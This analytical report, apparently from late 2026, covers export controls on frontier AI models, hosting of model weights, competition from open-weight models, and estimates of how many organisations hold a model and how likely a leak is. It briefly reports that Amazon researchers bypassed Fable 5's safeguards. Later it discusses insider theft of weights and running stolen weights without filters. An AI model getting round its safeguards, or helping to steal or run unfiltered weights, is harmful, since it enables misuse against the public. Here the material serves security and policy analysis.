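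Companies could store controlled weights abroad only if they had their headquarters in the United States or a close ally and their data centres met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nobody could send the weights to China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo.

These conditions applied to whoever stored the weights, unlike the EU and state laws. They would have mattered for Amazon's plan to install Claude at Akbank, because Turkey was not on the list of close allies. Amazon might have qualified as the American company storing the weights, but only if a building guarded by the bank had met the standards.

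#### Withdrawal and replacement

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The US Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because Commerce had not finished rescinding it. Companies therefore still had a legal duty to comply, although commentators often treated the announcement as the end of the rule.

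On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the old rule and removed the control category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The new rule controls processors instead. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing than a set limit, equal to roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

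The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, unless the recipient is a US company and the supplier reports the shipment. Two of the customers Amazon named for on-premises Claude are Brazilian, so whether Amazon needs a licence could depend on who counts as the recipient of an AI Factory's processors. If a Singaporean agency buys its own server for Gemini, the supplier would probably need a licence. No equivalent rule covers the model weights that will run on these machines.

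#### The order against Fable and Mythos

Commerce can still act against a single company without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check users' nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone. This probably explains why Fable 5 disappeared from Bedrock that summer. The order bound Anthropic, but it also affected the hosts and all their customers.

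Amazon also helped prompt the directive, because its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

Commerce exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had improved its filters and agreed to work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

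Lawyers doubted whether Commerce had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised, in three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued.

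The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is probably that foreign users could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the version of a program that computers run. A skilled person can reconstruct the source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS doesn't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But the essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably is a release of technology.

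Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the typical case, in which the weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border. An AI Factory in Turkey or a Gemini server in Singapore instead puts the weights abroad, even if they are encrypted. Commerce would have a much stronger legal case for controlling those installations than it had for controlling API access, but no general rule does so.

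### The argument over duties for hosts

BIS made the clearest official case for regulating companies that store weights. It considered the January 2025 controls necessary to protect US national security, and RAND's warning about less secure copies supports their storage conditions. A developer can write similar conditions into its contracts, but it has commercial reasons to accept weaker ones, and the contracts are mostly secret. A legal duty would let a regulator inspect hosts and would apply equally to competing hosts.

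The most common objection is cost. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the January rule, it called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, argued that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with a developer's duties. Cost is a good reason to spare a small firm that tunes a model on OpenAI's machines, but a much weaker reason to spare Amazon or Google, which already run guarded data centres and earn large sums from hosting.

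Duties on hosts could also duplicate those on developers. The EU's approach makes one company responsible for each model, so a regulator knows which company to contact. Cloud companies already have general security duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, but these aim to keep services running and protect data, and stealing a copy of a model's weights may not disrupt any service. A new law could avoid most of the overlap by covering only what the host controls, such as its staff's access to weights.

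Reports about hosts' security might help attackers, particularly if the reports revealed which buildings hold which models. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The same approach could work for hosts, with the details going to a regulator in confidence. Classified systems would still be difficult, because a state regulator is unlikely to inspect, for example, the copy of o3 at Los Alamos.

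Laws that require hosts to look for misuse seriously threaten customers' privacy. If the law had required Microsoft to read the Israeli defence ministry's files, for example, the company could no longer have promised privacy to any of its customers. Requiring hosts to protect model weights threatens privacy much less, because a host can log which of its engineers accessed the weights without recording any prompts.

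Others doubt that such controls can work. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track serial numbers and visit storage sites, and that a model sold as a cloud service has none. The argument is persuasive for API access but less so for partner hosting and on-premises deployment, because inspectors can visit a host's data centre and Google already records the serial numbers of servers that run Gemini at customers' sites.

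The case for a duty is therefore strongest for companies that could read the weights, such as a host that holds the decryption keys or a customer with a direct licence. It is weaker for a bank with a sealed installation, because the bank cannot open the file it would be responsible for, although it does control physical access to the machine. For customers who only fine-tune on a provider's service, it would be more useful to require the provider to test whether the tuned copy still refuses harmful requests.

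## Market evidence on pressure from open-weight models

No law requires developers to install closed models on customers' premises, so their reasons for doing so are mainly commercial. One may be competition from open-weight models. A bank that must keep its data on site can download a model such as DeepSeek and run it there, so a developer that refuses to install its own model may lose the customer. Companies used open-weight models much more in 2026, which fits this explanation. But Google announced its on-premises product in April 2025, when companies were using open-weight models less, and the deals could have several other causes.

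### How much companies use open-weight models

Estimates of open models' share range from 4% to 56%, mainly because they count different things. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, publishes an annual report on business AI. Its *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of companies' usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but at only 4% of their spending. Menlo paid the polling company Morning Consult to survey 400 US decision-makers in September, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

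Open models receive a smaller share of spending than their 19% share of tokens because they cost less. Companies paid an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 million tokens from open models cost $2.47 and 81 million from closed models cost $56.70, so open models receive 4.2% of the money.

Databricks, a data and AI software company, publishes figures from a product that routes business customers' requests to different models. *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that among more than 10,000 organisations, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to about 33% in September, then levelled off while OpenAI was cutting its prices. It was 30.9% in early November. At Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight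 models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*), up from 7% the previous December (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

| Source of the figure | Sample | What it counts | Open-weight share | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 400 US decision-makers, September 2026 | Companies' usage; spending | 19%; 4% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Databricks | Over 10,000 organisations, November 2026 | Tokens sent to models it hosts | 30.9% | Sells access to open and closed models |
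| Vercel | Customers of its AI service, August 2026 | Tokens | 56% | Sells access to open and closed models |

Token use is a poor guide to how many companies have adopted a model, because one company running AI agents heavily can use more tokens than thousands of others. Databricks also found that the share of companies using a single model provider fell from 64% in July to 28% in November. But it counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, so a company that tests a second provider even once permanently leaves the single-provider group.

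Surveys of large companies suggest that fewer have switched. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. More than a third preferred closed models, and that preference was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) still described open-weight models as "far from the norm" in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries. An executive at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients talked about them constantly but he had not seen them used at scale.

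The surveys also have problems. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the organisations that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who collects data on open models, calls all the measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise".

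The main weakness of the evidence about on-premises deployment is that the largest datasets leave it out. Databricks counts tokens sent to models on its own service, so a bank that runs DeepSeek on its own servers doesn't appear. The best evidence about models run on companies' own machines is indirect. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure (27%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

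### Capability and price

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's measurements, puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from a UK government institute.

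The pressure on closed developers could have grown even though the gap on Epoch's general measure did not shrink. Most companies need a model that can do a particular job, and an open model that stays four months behind can still do more jobs each year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that almost nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. They thought that in the previous two months, newer models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 had become able to do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

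For on-premises use, open-weight models should be compared with the closed models that customers can install there. In June 2026, Google's standard package for a connected server offered only Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model scores 140.4 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, and 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. At two bytes per weight, gpt-oss-120b needs about 240 gigabytes, so it would easily fit on Google's specified server. A customer choosing on general ability alone would have had little reason to pay for Gemini.

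Google was already previewing newer Flash models for these sites, and the index doesn't measure everything customers pay for, such as support from a large supplier. The comparison still shows that Google faced serious competition on customers' own hardware.

The Claude models that Amazon plans to install are much stronger. Mozilla's report puts the best open model only two points behind Claude Fable 5 on one general index, at 30% of the price. But Fable 5 clearly outperformed Kimi K3 on professional work graded by experts, which is probably closer to what a bank or a legal technology company needs.

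The price gap between open-weight and closed models depends on which models are compared. In July the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper (Tunguz (2026)). Some closed models are cheap too, so a company may be able to cut its bill without switching to open-weight ones. On Databricks' coding tests, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same share of tasks (89.1%), but Luna cost $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62.

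These prices are for hosted services, where customers pay for what they use. A company with its own server pays for the machine whether or not it is busy, and a server that is idle half the time costs twice as much per token as one in constant use. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of organisations with AI in production said the graphics processors they used were idle at least half the time. Low API prices for open models are therefore weak evidence that running them on site saves money, except for companies with heavy and steady demand.

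### Executives' warnings and "sovereign AI"

In July 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir both warned that AI developers could absorb their customers' know-how. Satya Nadella of Microsoft published an essay on what he called the "Reverse Information Paradox", according to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*. He argued that a company pays for a model once in money and again with the private knowledge it must reveal to make the model useful. In a television interview later that month, he said that a company without control of this knowledge had "essentially outsourced your thinking". He advised companies to keep all the data on how employees use AI and eventually use it to tune an open-weight model.

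Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of*, points out that Microsoft would profit if companies followed Nadella's advice, because many would run those models on cloud computers rented from Microsoft. Customers could follow the advice without owning any machines, so it is better evidence of demand for control over data than of demand for on-premises models.

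Alex Karp of Palantir made a harsher version of the argument. According to SiliconANGLE's *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026), he thinks the developers intend to extract companies' knowledge and destroy the advantage it gives them. Palantir sells software that connects AI models to organisations' data, and Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes it as both competing and cooperating with the developers he criticised. 鲍's *Palantir喊出“忍无可忍”的背后* recounts that Karp admitted he wasn't neutral but said he was speaking for American business. He claimed every large customer he met was furious with the AI companies, but nobody outside Palantir can check this.

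OpenAI and Anthropic state that they don't train models on business customers' data by default, but some large customers were not reassured. In September, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware), citing The Information, reported that companies had limited which models their staff could use and for which tasks. This is better evidence than the speeches, because a company gives something up when it restricts its staff's use of models. However, Nvidia and Palantir both have commercial reasons to want alternatives to the leading developers.

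Executives have started to call this kind of control "sovereign AI", a term that used to refer mainly to governments. For a company, it can mean anything from owning the processors to running an open-weight model in its own cloud account. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) traces much of the recent interest to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026. A consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, warned that a company that brings a model in-house also takes on a lot of responsibility for running it.

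Anthropic responded most directly to complaints about retention in September, when it announced a way for customers to store the records themselves. That option, or an open-weight model in a cloud account, may satisfy many companies that want control over their data. Surveys of interest in sovereign AI therefore probably overstate demand for on-premises models.

### Timing

If competition from open-weight models had been the main cause of on-premises deals, the deals should have followed periods when companies were adopting those models quickly. The evidence that they did is mixed.

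| Date | Closed developers and hosts | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI agrees to install a model at Los Alamos | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| April 2025 | Google announces Gemini for customers' own sites | Companies' use is falling |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss | Closed models dominate business use |
| December 2025 | Amazon launches AI Factories, without Claude | About 11% of business usage |
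| May 2026 | OpenAI starts to close its fine-tuning service | Open models trail by about four months |
| December 2026 | Amazon adds Claude and OpenAI models to AI Factories | 19% of business usage in September, after rapid growth |

Google's announcement is the hardest to explain by competition. According to a mid-2025 Menlo report covered by BigDATAwire, the open-source share of companies' AI workloads had dropped from 19% to 13% in six months, as closed models improved faster. Customers' behaviour therefore gave Google little reason to hurry, though it may still have worried about the future, since DeepSeek's R1 had attracted enormous attention in January.

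The timing of Amazon's announcement fits much better with pressure from open-weight models, because it came at the end of a year in which open-weight use had surged. But the surge began around the middle of the year. Amazon had to prepare hardware that met Anthropic's security requirements before it could offer Claude, and it probably started that work before the summer. The surge could still have strengthened a decision the companies had already made, or persuaded Anthropic to include its strongest general model.

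### Other explanations

#### Regulation and government secrecy

Some customers have to keep data on site whatever models are available. Google said its 2025 on-premises product was for organisations that regulation or the volume of their data had limited to open-source models. This is the most direct statement linking an on-premises product to open models.

Regulation can explain why a bank wants to run a model on its own premises, and competition from open-weight models gives it an alternative if a closed developer refuses. Without open-weight models, the bank might wait, use an older kind of software or do without. The developer would still want the bank's business, but would lose less by making it wait.

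Data-residency laws, which require data to stay in a particular country, are a weaker explanation by themselves. A cloud company with a data centre in that country can often satisfy them, so they don't necessarily require machines in the customer's own building. Bank supervisors can ask for more, such as control over suppliers and access to records, but Amazon hasn't said that a supervisor's rule led to its deal with Akbank.

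Government secrecy explains OpenAI's deal for an isolated machine at Los Alamos better than competition does, though it doesn't explain why a Brazilian oil company would want Claude. Competition may have had some influence on the Los Alamos deal, since the laboratory could have installed an open-weight model instead, but OpenAI also gained a prestigious customer and closer relations with the US government.

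The early customers don't settle the matter. Google and Amazon have named nine: three government agencies, three telecoms and technology companies, a bank, a legal technology company and an oil company. Most handle sensitive or valuable data, as we would expect if regulation and secrecy were driving demand. But Kulp found open-weight models most popular in these same kinds of organisations. It would help to know how many of the nine had been running open-weight models, and whether they stopped when they got a closed one. The sample is also biased, because suppliers choose well-known customers for their announcements.

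#### Selling hardware

Cloud companies earn money from installing machines, whichever model a customer prefers. Amazon launched AI Factories a year before it could offer Claude in them, so it already had a business in customers' data centres and needed good models for it. Offering Claude there makes Amazon's machines more attractive than those of suppliers that offer only open-weight models. Competition from open-weight models therefore affects Amazon's sales of machines as well as Anthropic's sales of models.

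Hardware companies promote the move as well. Bryan Cantrill, the technology chief of Oxide, which sells racks of servers, said in November that businesses want to run open-weight models on site mainly for economic reasons, with keeping their data on site a close second (Knight (2026), in *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*). Oxide benefits if buyers believe him, but his account is consistent with Mozilla's finding that cost is also the main obstacle, because only large and steady users are likely to save money by owning machines.

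#### Better protection for the weights

Anthropic would have taken a much larger risk by sending Claude to a customer's building before it could protect the weights there. Amazon introduced its Nitro v7 hardware at the same conference where it announced Claude for AI Factories. Google also built its on-premises Gemini around confidential computing. These dates match the deals more closely than those of any other proposed cause.

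Hardware that better protects model weights makes a deal possible but doesn't give the developer a reason to want it. Mistral and Cohere, whose models are less valuable to thieves, licensed weights to customers without waiting for such hardware. The hardware probably determined when Anthropic and OpenAI could enter the market but didn't create the demand.

### What closed developers did instead

Several decisions by closed developers are difficult to reconcile with strong pressure to give customers more control. OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning, although tuning is one of the main attractions of open weights. According to Menlo's survey, the share of AI developers who retrain models rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Lambert reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models. OpenAI is withdrawing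 from a small but growing business in which open-weight models were doing well. It may have decided that it couldn't compete there profitably, in which case competition led it to give customers less control.

Developers have also kept their most sensitive models away from ordinary customers. Only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos, and Amazon will offer Claude Fable on site only in some places. Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cyber skills, so a developer loses less business by restricting access. Competition may still have some effect, but these restrictions show that it is limited.

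Closed developers have little cause for alarm about revenue so far. According to Menlo, the leading developers' share of business AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in the same year that open models' share of usage rose. Total spending grew more than fivefold, to $177 billion. A developer in this position might well sell on-premises models to win new customers rather than out of fear of losing existing ones.

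#### Publishing open weights

OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI scored gpt-oss at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, so OpenAI kept its stronger model closed. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B published eleven days before gpt-oss scored 146, so gpt-oss didn't take the lead among open models. Google published Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, in April 2026 with some restrictions on its use.

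Amazon followed with its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, the same month it announced Claude for AI Factories. All three companies now offer both open-weight and closed models. Anthropic has only closed models, so it has more reason than OpenAI to want a sealed product for customers who insist on running everything on site.

These releases are good evidence that closed developers take open-weight competition seriously, since the developers gave away models that cost a lot to make. They are also evidence that a developer can respond without installing its best models anywhere. The releases seem to have had little commercial success in the US. According to Menlo's survey, Chinese models account for 89% of US companies' spending on open models and Meta's Llama for 7%, which leaves about 4% for all others, including gpt-oss and Gemma. Spending figures may miss companies that run free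 models on machines they already own.

### How strong the causal claim is

Open-weight models probably made closed developers more willing to sell on-premises deployment. Google described its target customers as users of open models, and companies could install free models that were competitive with its early on-premises offering. The developers' own open releases also show that they were aware of the competition. The case is stronger for Amazon's deal in 2026 than for Google's in 2025.

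The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that developers would have kept their models off customers' premises without competition from open-weight models. Banks and governments had other reasons to pay for on-site models, cloud companies wanted to sell machines, and improved hardware made the risk of on-site deployment acceptable. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each reason mattered. Executives' speeches and launch announcements give only the motives they are willing to state publicly, and surveys show only that open-weight use and on-premises offers grew at about the same time.

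Records of lost sales would be much better evidence. If Anthropic or Google had repeatedly lost bids to open-weight models because it couldn't install its own on customers' premises, and then changed its policy, the claim would be hard to dispute. Competition will also look like a more important cause than it does now if companies without strict data rules start to buy sealed closed models mainly in place of open-weight ones.

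## How many parties hold a frontier model

For a leading closed model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, probably between one and eight organisations can copy the weights, while hundreds of thousands can probably query the model. Developers don't publish these counts, so each figure in the table is documented, inferred or assumed. Documented figures come from a company's or government's own statements, inferred figures follow from such statements by a step or two of reasoning, and assumed figures are guesses at the right order of magnitude.

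| Way of holding the model | Opus 5.5, low | Opus 5.5, high | Mythos 5.2, low | Mythos 5.2, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and copy the weights | 1 (documented) | 8 (assumed) | 1 (documented) | 8 (assumed) |
| Run the machines | 3 (inferred) | 8 (assumed) | 2 (documented) | 8 (assumed) |
| Have a sealed copy on site | 0 (inferred) | 10 (assumed) | 0 (inferred) | 5 (assumed) |
| Retrain the model | 1 (documented) | 8 (assumed) | 1 (documented) | 8 (assumed) |
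| Query the model | 100,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 100 (inferred) | 2,000 (assumed) |

The figures are numbers of organisations, and one organisation can appear in several rows. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, while Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to approved users.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic can certainly read and copy the weights. The low figure of one is correct if every host's protections work, even against its own senior engineers. The high figure adds Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which own machines on which Claude probably runs, and allows for three suppliers that Anthropic hasn't named. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected the weights to become harder to protect as new computing power comes online at providers with uneven security, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

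At least three organisations run Opus 5.5. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed the earlier Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, and Opus 5.5 is probably available on all four too. Amazon and Google run the model on their own clouds. Anthropic runs it on machines supplied by Microsoft and SpaceX, so those two companies count only in the high figure.

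The number of data centres is larger and harder to estimate. A cloud company can serve one model from many regions, with several data centres in each, and neither Anthropic nor its hosts seem to have published a total. A range of 20 to 200 is plausible, but it is an assumption.

Probably nobody has a sealed copy of Opus yet, because Amazon only announced on-premises Claude on 2 December 2026 and an AI Factory takes months to install. Amazon described Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras as "among" the interested organisations, so there are others. The high estimate of ten assumes that a few unnamed customers already had an AI Factory and that some of them share it with partner organisations.

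Customers don't seem able to retrain any Opus model. In February, the most capable base for the models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic had not evaluated those tuned models for alignment, and it considered many such little-used or weak models low-risk regardless of how they behaved. But anyone who can read a model's weights can also retrain it, so the high estimate of how many parties can retrain a model is again eight.

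Claude Gov does not add to the Opus count because its most capable version in February was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That version ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic said it had trained Claude Gov further to refuse fewer national security requests. Claude Gov therefore has its own weights, which Amazon also has to protect. A complete count for all of Anthropic's models would include such variants.

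Anyone can sign up to query Opus, so the figures for querying are only a rough indication of scale. The number of customers with zero data retention would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published it. Anthropic designed its alternative to zero retention, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, most of whom presumably had strict privacy rules, so probably at least 100 customers have zero retention. For its most capable models, Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude extend zero retention to their own business customers, so a list of Anthropic's direct contracts would miss some of the organisations that benefit.

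### Claude Mythos 5.2

The best published figures concern earlier Mythos models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join, for a total of roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

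The US government had approved more than 100 American organisations to use the newer Mythos 5 by 27 June, about two weeks after its order against the model, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The low figure in the table is based on the assumption that at least as many now have Mythos 5.2.

Access has become easier since then. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). There are now three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. A post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), reports that individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can get the tier for simulated attacks.

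Anthropic is still admitting organisations beyond the large companies that started Glasswing. Distronode (2026) announced that Anthropic had approved it for Defense Access on 7 November, to do security work on its own code, products and systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a total since the merger. The high figure of 2,000 assumes the programme has grown tenfold since June, which may be too generous.

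Far fewer organisations can query Mythos 5.2 than Opus 5.5, but the number that could copy the weights is probably about the same. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and differ only in their filters. If the same is true of version 5.2, every host that runs Fable 5.2 has the weights of Mythos 5.2. A thief who copied them from a host could run the model without the filters.

Amazon doesn't offer Mythos on customers' premises, but it plans to offer Fable there in some countries, and those sealed machines would contain the Mythos weights too. Restricting Mythos therefore does very little to limit where someone could steal it, though it greatly limits who can misuse it through an account.

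### Earlier estimates

Few people have tried to count holders. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, which made two holders (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Counted the same way, GPT-6 Astra now has at least three holders (OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon) and probably a fourth, because Google has begun to offer it in a private preview.

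Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a more detailed attempt for Claude in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he inferred from the regions where customers could use Claude that its weights were in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. He argued that a team from one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could extract the weights because it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

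The method can go wrong because a cloud company can offer a model without having its weights. In April 2026, five months after Habryka's post, Claude in Microsoft Foundry was still running on infrastructure that Anthropic hosted. His conclusion about Amazon and Google is much safer, since those companies run Claude themselves.

#### How many people

Habryka also estimated how many people could reach the weights. Anthropic's security policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Habryka thought this group was 50 to 100 people if it covered only Anthropic's staff, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included employees of the cloud companies. He gave no calculation for either figure.

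Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, said that Anthropic extended its protections to everywhere it deployed models, including cloud platforms. Holden Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected insiders at Anthropic to outnumber those outside it. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, since a thief would be willing to break the rules, and that data-centre executives could more or less walk up to the machines.

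Karnofsky and Habryka were partly counting different people. Karnofsky's figure covers those whom a company trusts with the weights, and Habryka's larger one covers those who could get near a machine that uses them. Someone near a machine still can't easily copy the weights out of its memory, especially on a system like Amazon's Mantle that blocks remote logins. But the larger group matters if someone finds a way round the controls. Anthropic has since reduced the number of its own staff with permanent access, but has not said how many still have it.

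Two-party authorisation, a common safeguard under which one person can't act alone, also works much better in a small group than in a large one. Anthropic listed it among its protections for model weights in May 2025. If one person in a thousand would help to steal a model given the chance, a group of 100 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such person, but only about a 0.5% chance of containing two or more. In a group of 3,000, the chance of two or more would be about 80%. These figures don't estimate the risk of theft, because the one in a thousand is invented and the two people would still have to find each other and hold the right positions.

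### The chance that at least one copy leaks

A thief needs only one copy. If each copy has a probability p of leaking in a year, it stays safe with probability 1 − p. If there are n copies and their risks are independent, all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Copies | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
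| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

These values of p are illustrative, because the known leaks are too skewed a sample to supply a real one.

For a rough comparison, Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights within a year. If the three are equally likely to try and decide independently, that is about 2% each. A p of 1% would then mean that half of the attempts succeed. Karnofsky found the scenario unlikely and didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. But the 6% leaves out criminals, foreign governments and employees acting alone, so the total risk could be higher.

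The result also depends on what counts as a copy. If Opus 5.5 is in 100 data centres and each has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the four cloud companies and Anthropic count as one copy each, the chance is about 5%. Data centres owned by the same company share administrators, software and security teams, so their risks are far from independent. Five is therefore closer to the right number for attacks through a company's staff or software. Counting every building makes more sense for physical break-ins, but the chance of a leak from each one should then be much lower.

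Risk also builds up over time. If five copies each have a 1% annual risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 22%, although by then the model will be worth much less to a thief.

#### A flaw that many sites share

Sealed installations use similar hardware, so one discovery could weaken all of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that attackers learn of a hardware flaw, that each site then has a 20% chance of losing its weights, and that sites are otherwise safe. Each site's annual risk is 1%. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4.5% with ten sites and 5% with 100 sites. If the risks were independent, the chance with 100 sites would be 63%.

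In this example, adding sites beyond about ten barely changes the risk, which depends mostly on the chance that the flaw exists. If it does exist, a leak somewhere is almost certain, and the developer has to repair every site at once. The TEE.fail attack defeated protections on both Intel and AMD servers, so a single weakness can affect more than one manufacturer. More sites would also make such a flaw more valuable to find, so the 5% would probably rise.

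#### Sealed sites with a lower risk

If the seals work well, on-premises sites add little to the risk of a leak. For example, if five hosts each have a 1% risk, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9%. Adding 100 sealed sites with a 0.01% risk each raises it to 5.8%. If each sealed site's risk is instead 0.1%, the chance rises to 14%, and the sealed sites contribute more of it than the hosts do.

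It matters a great deal whether a seal makes theft ten times or a hundred times less likely, but there is no good public evidence for either figure. The low end of the range also does not apply to every customer, because an intelligence service has more time, skill and privacy than a bank's technicians.

#### One careless site

When copies have different risks, the chance that all stay safe is the product of each copy's chance of staying safe. Suppose four careful hosts each have a 0.1% risk of a leak and a fifth has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one leak is 10.4%. Taking the model away from all four careful hosts would lower it only to 10%, while halving the fifth host's risk would lower it to 5.4%. In a case like this, the number of copies is a poor guide to the risk, and the developer would gain most by inspecting its weakest partner.

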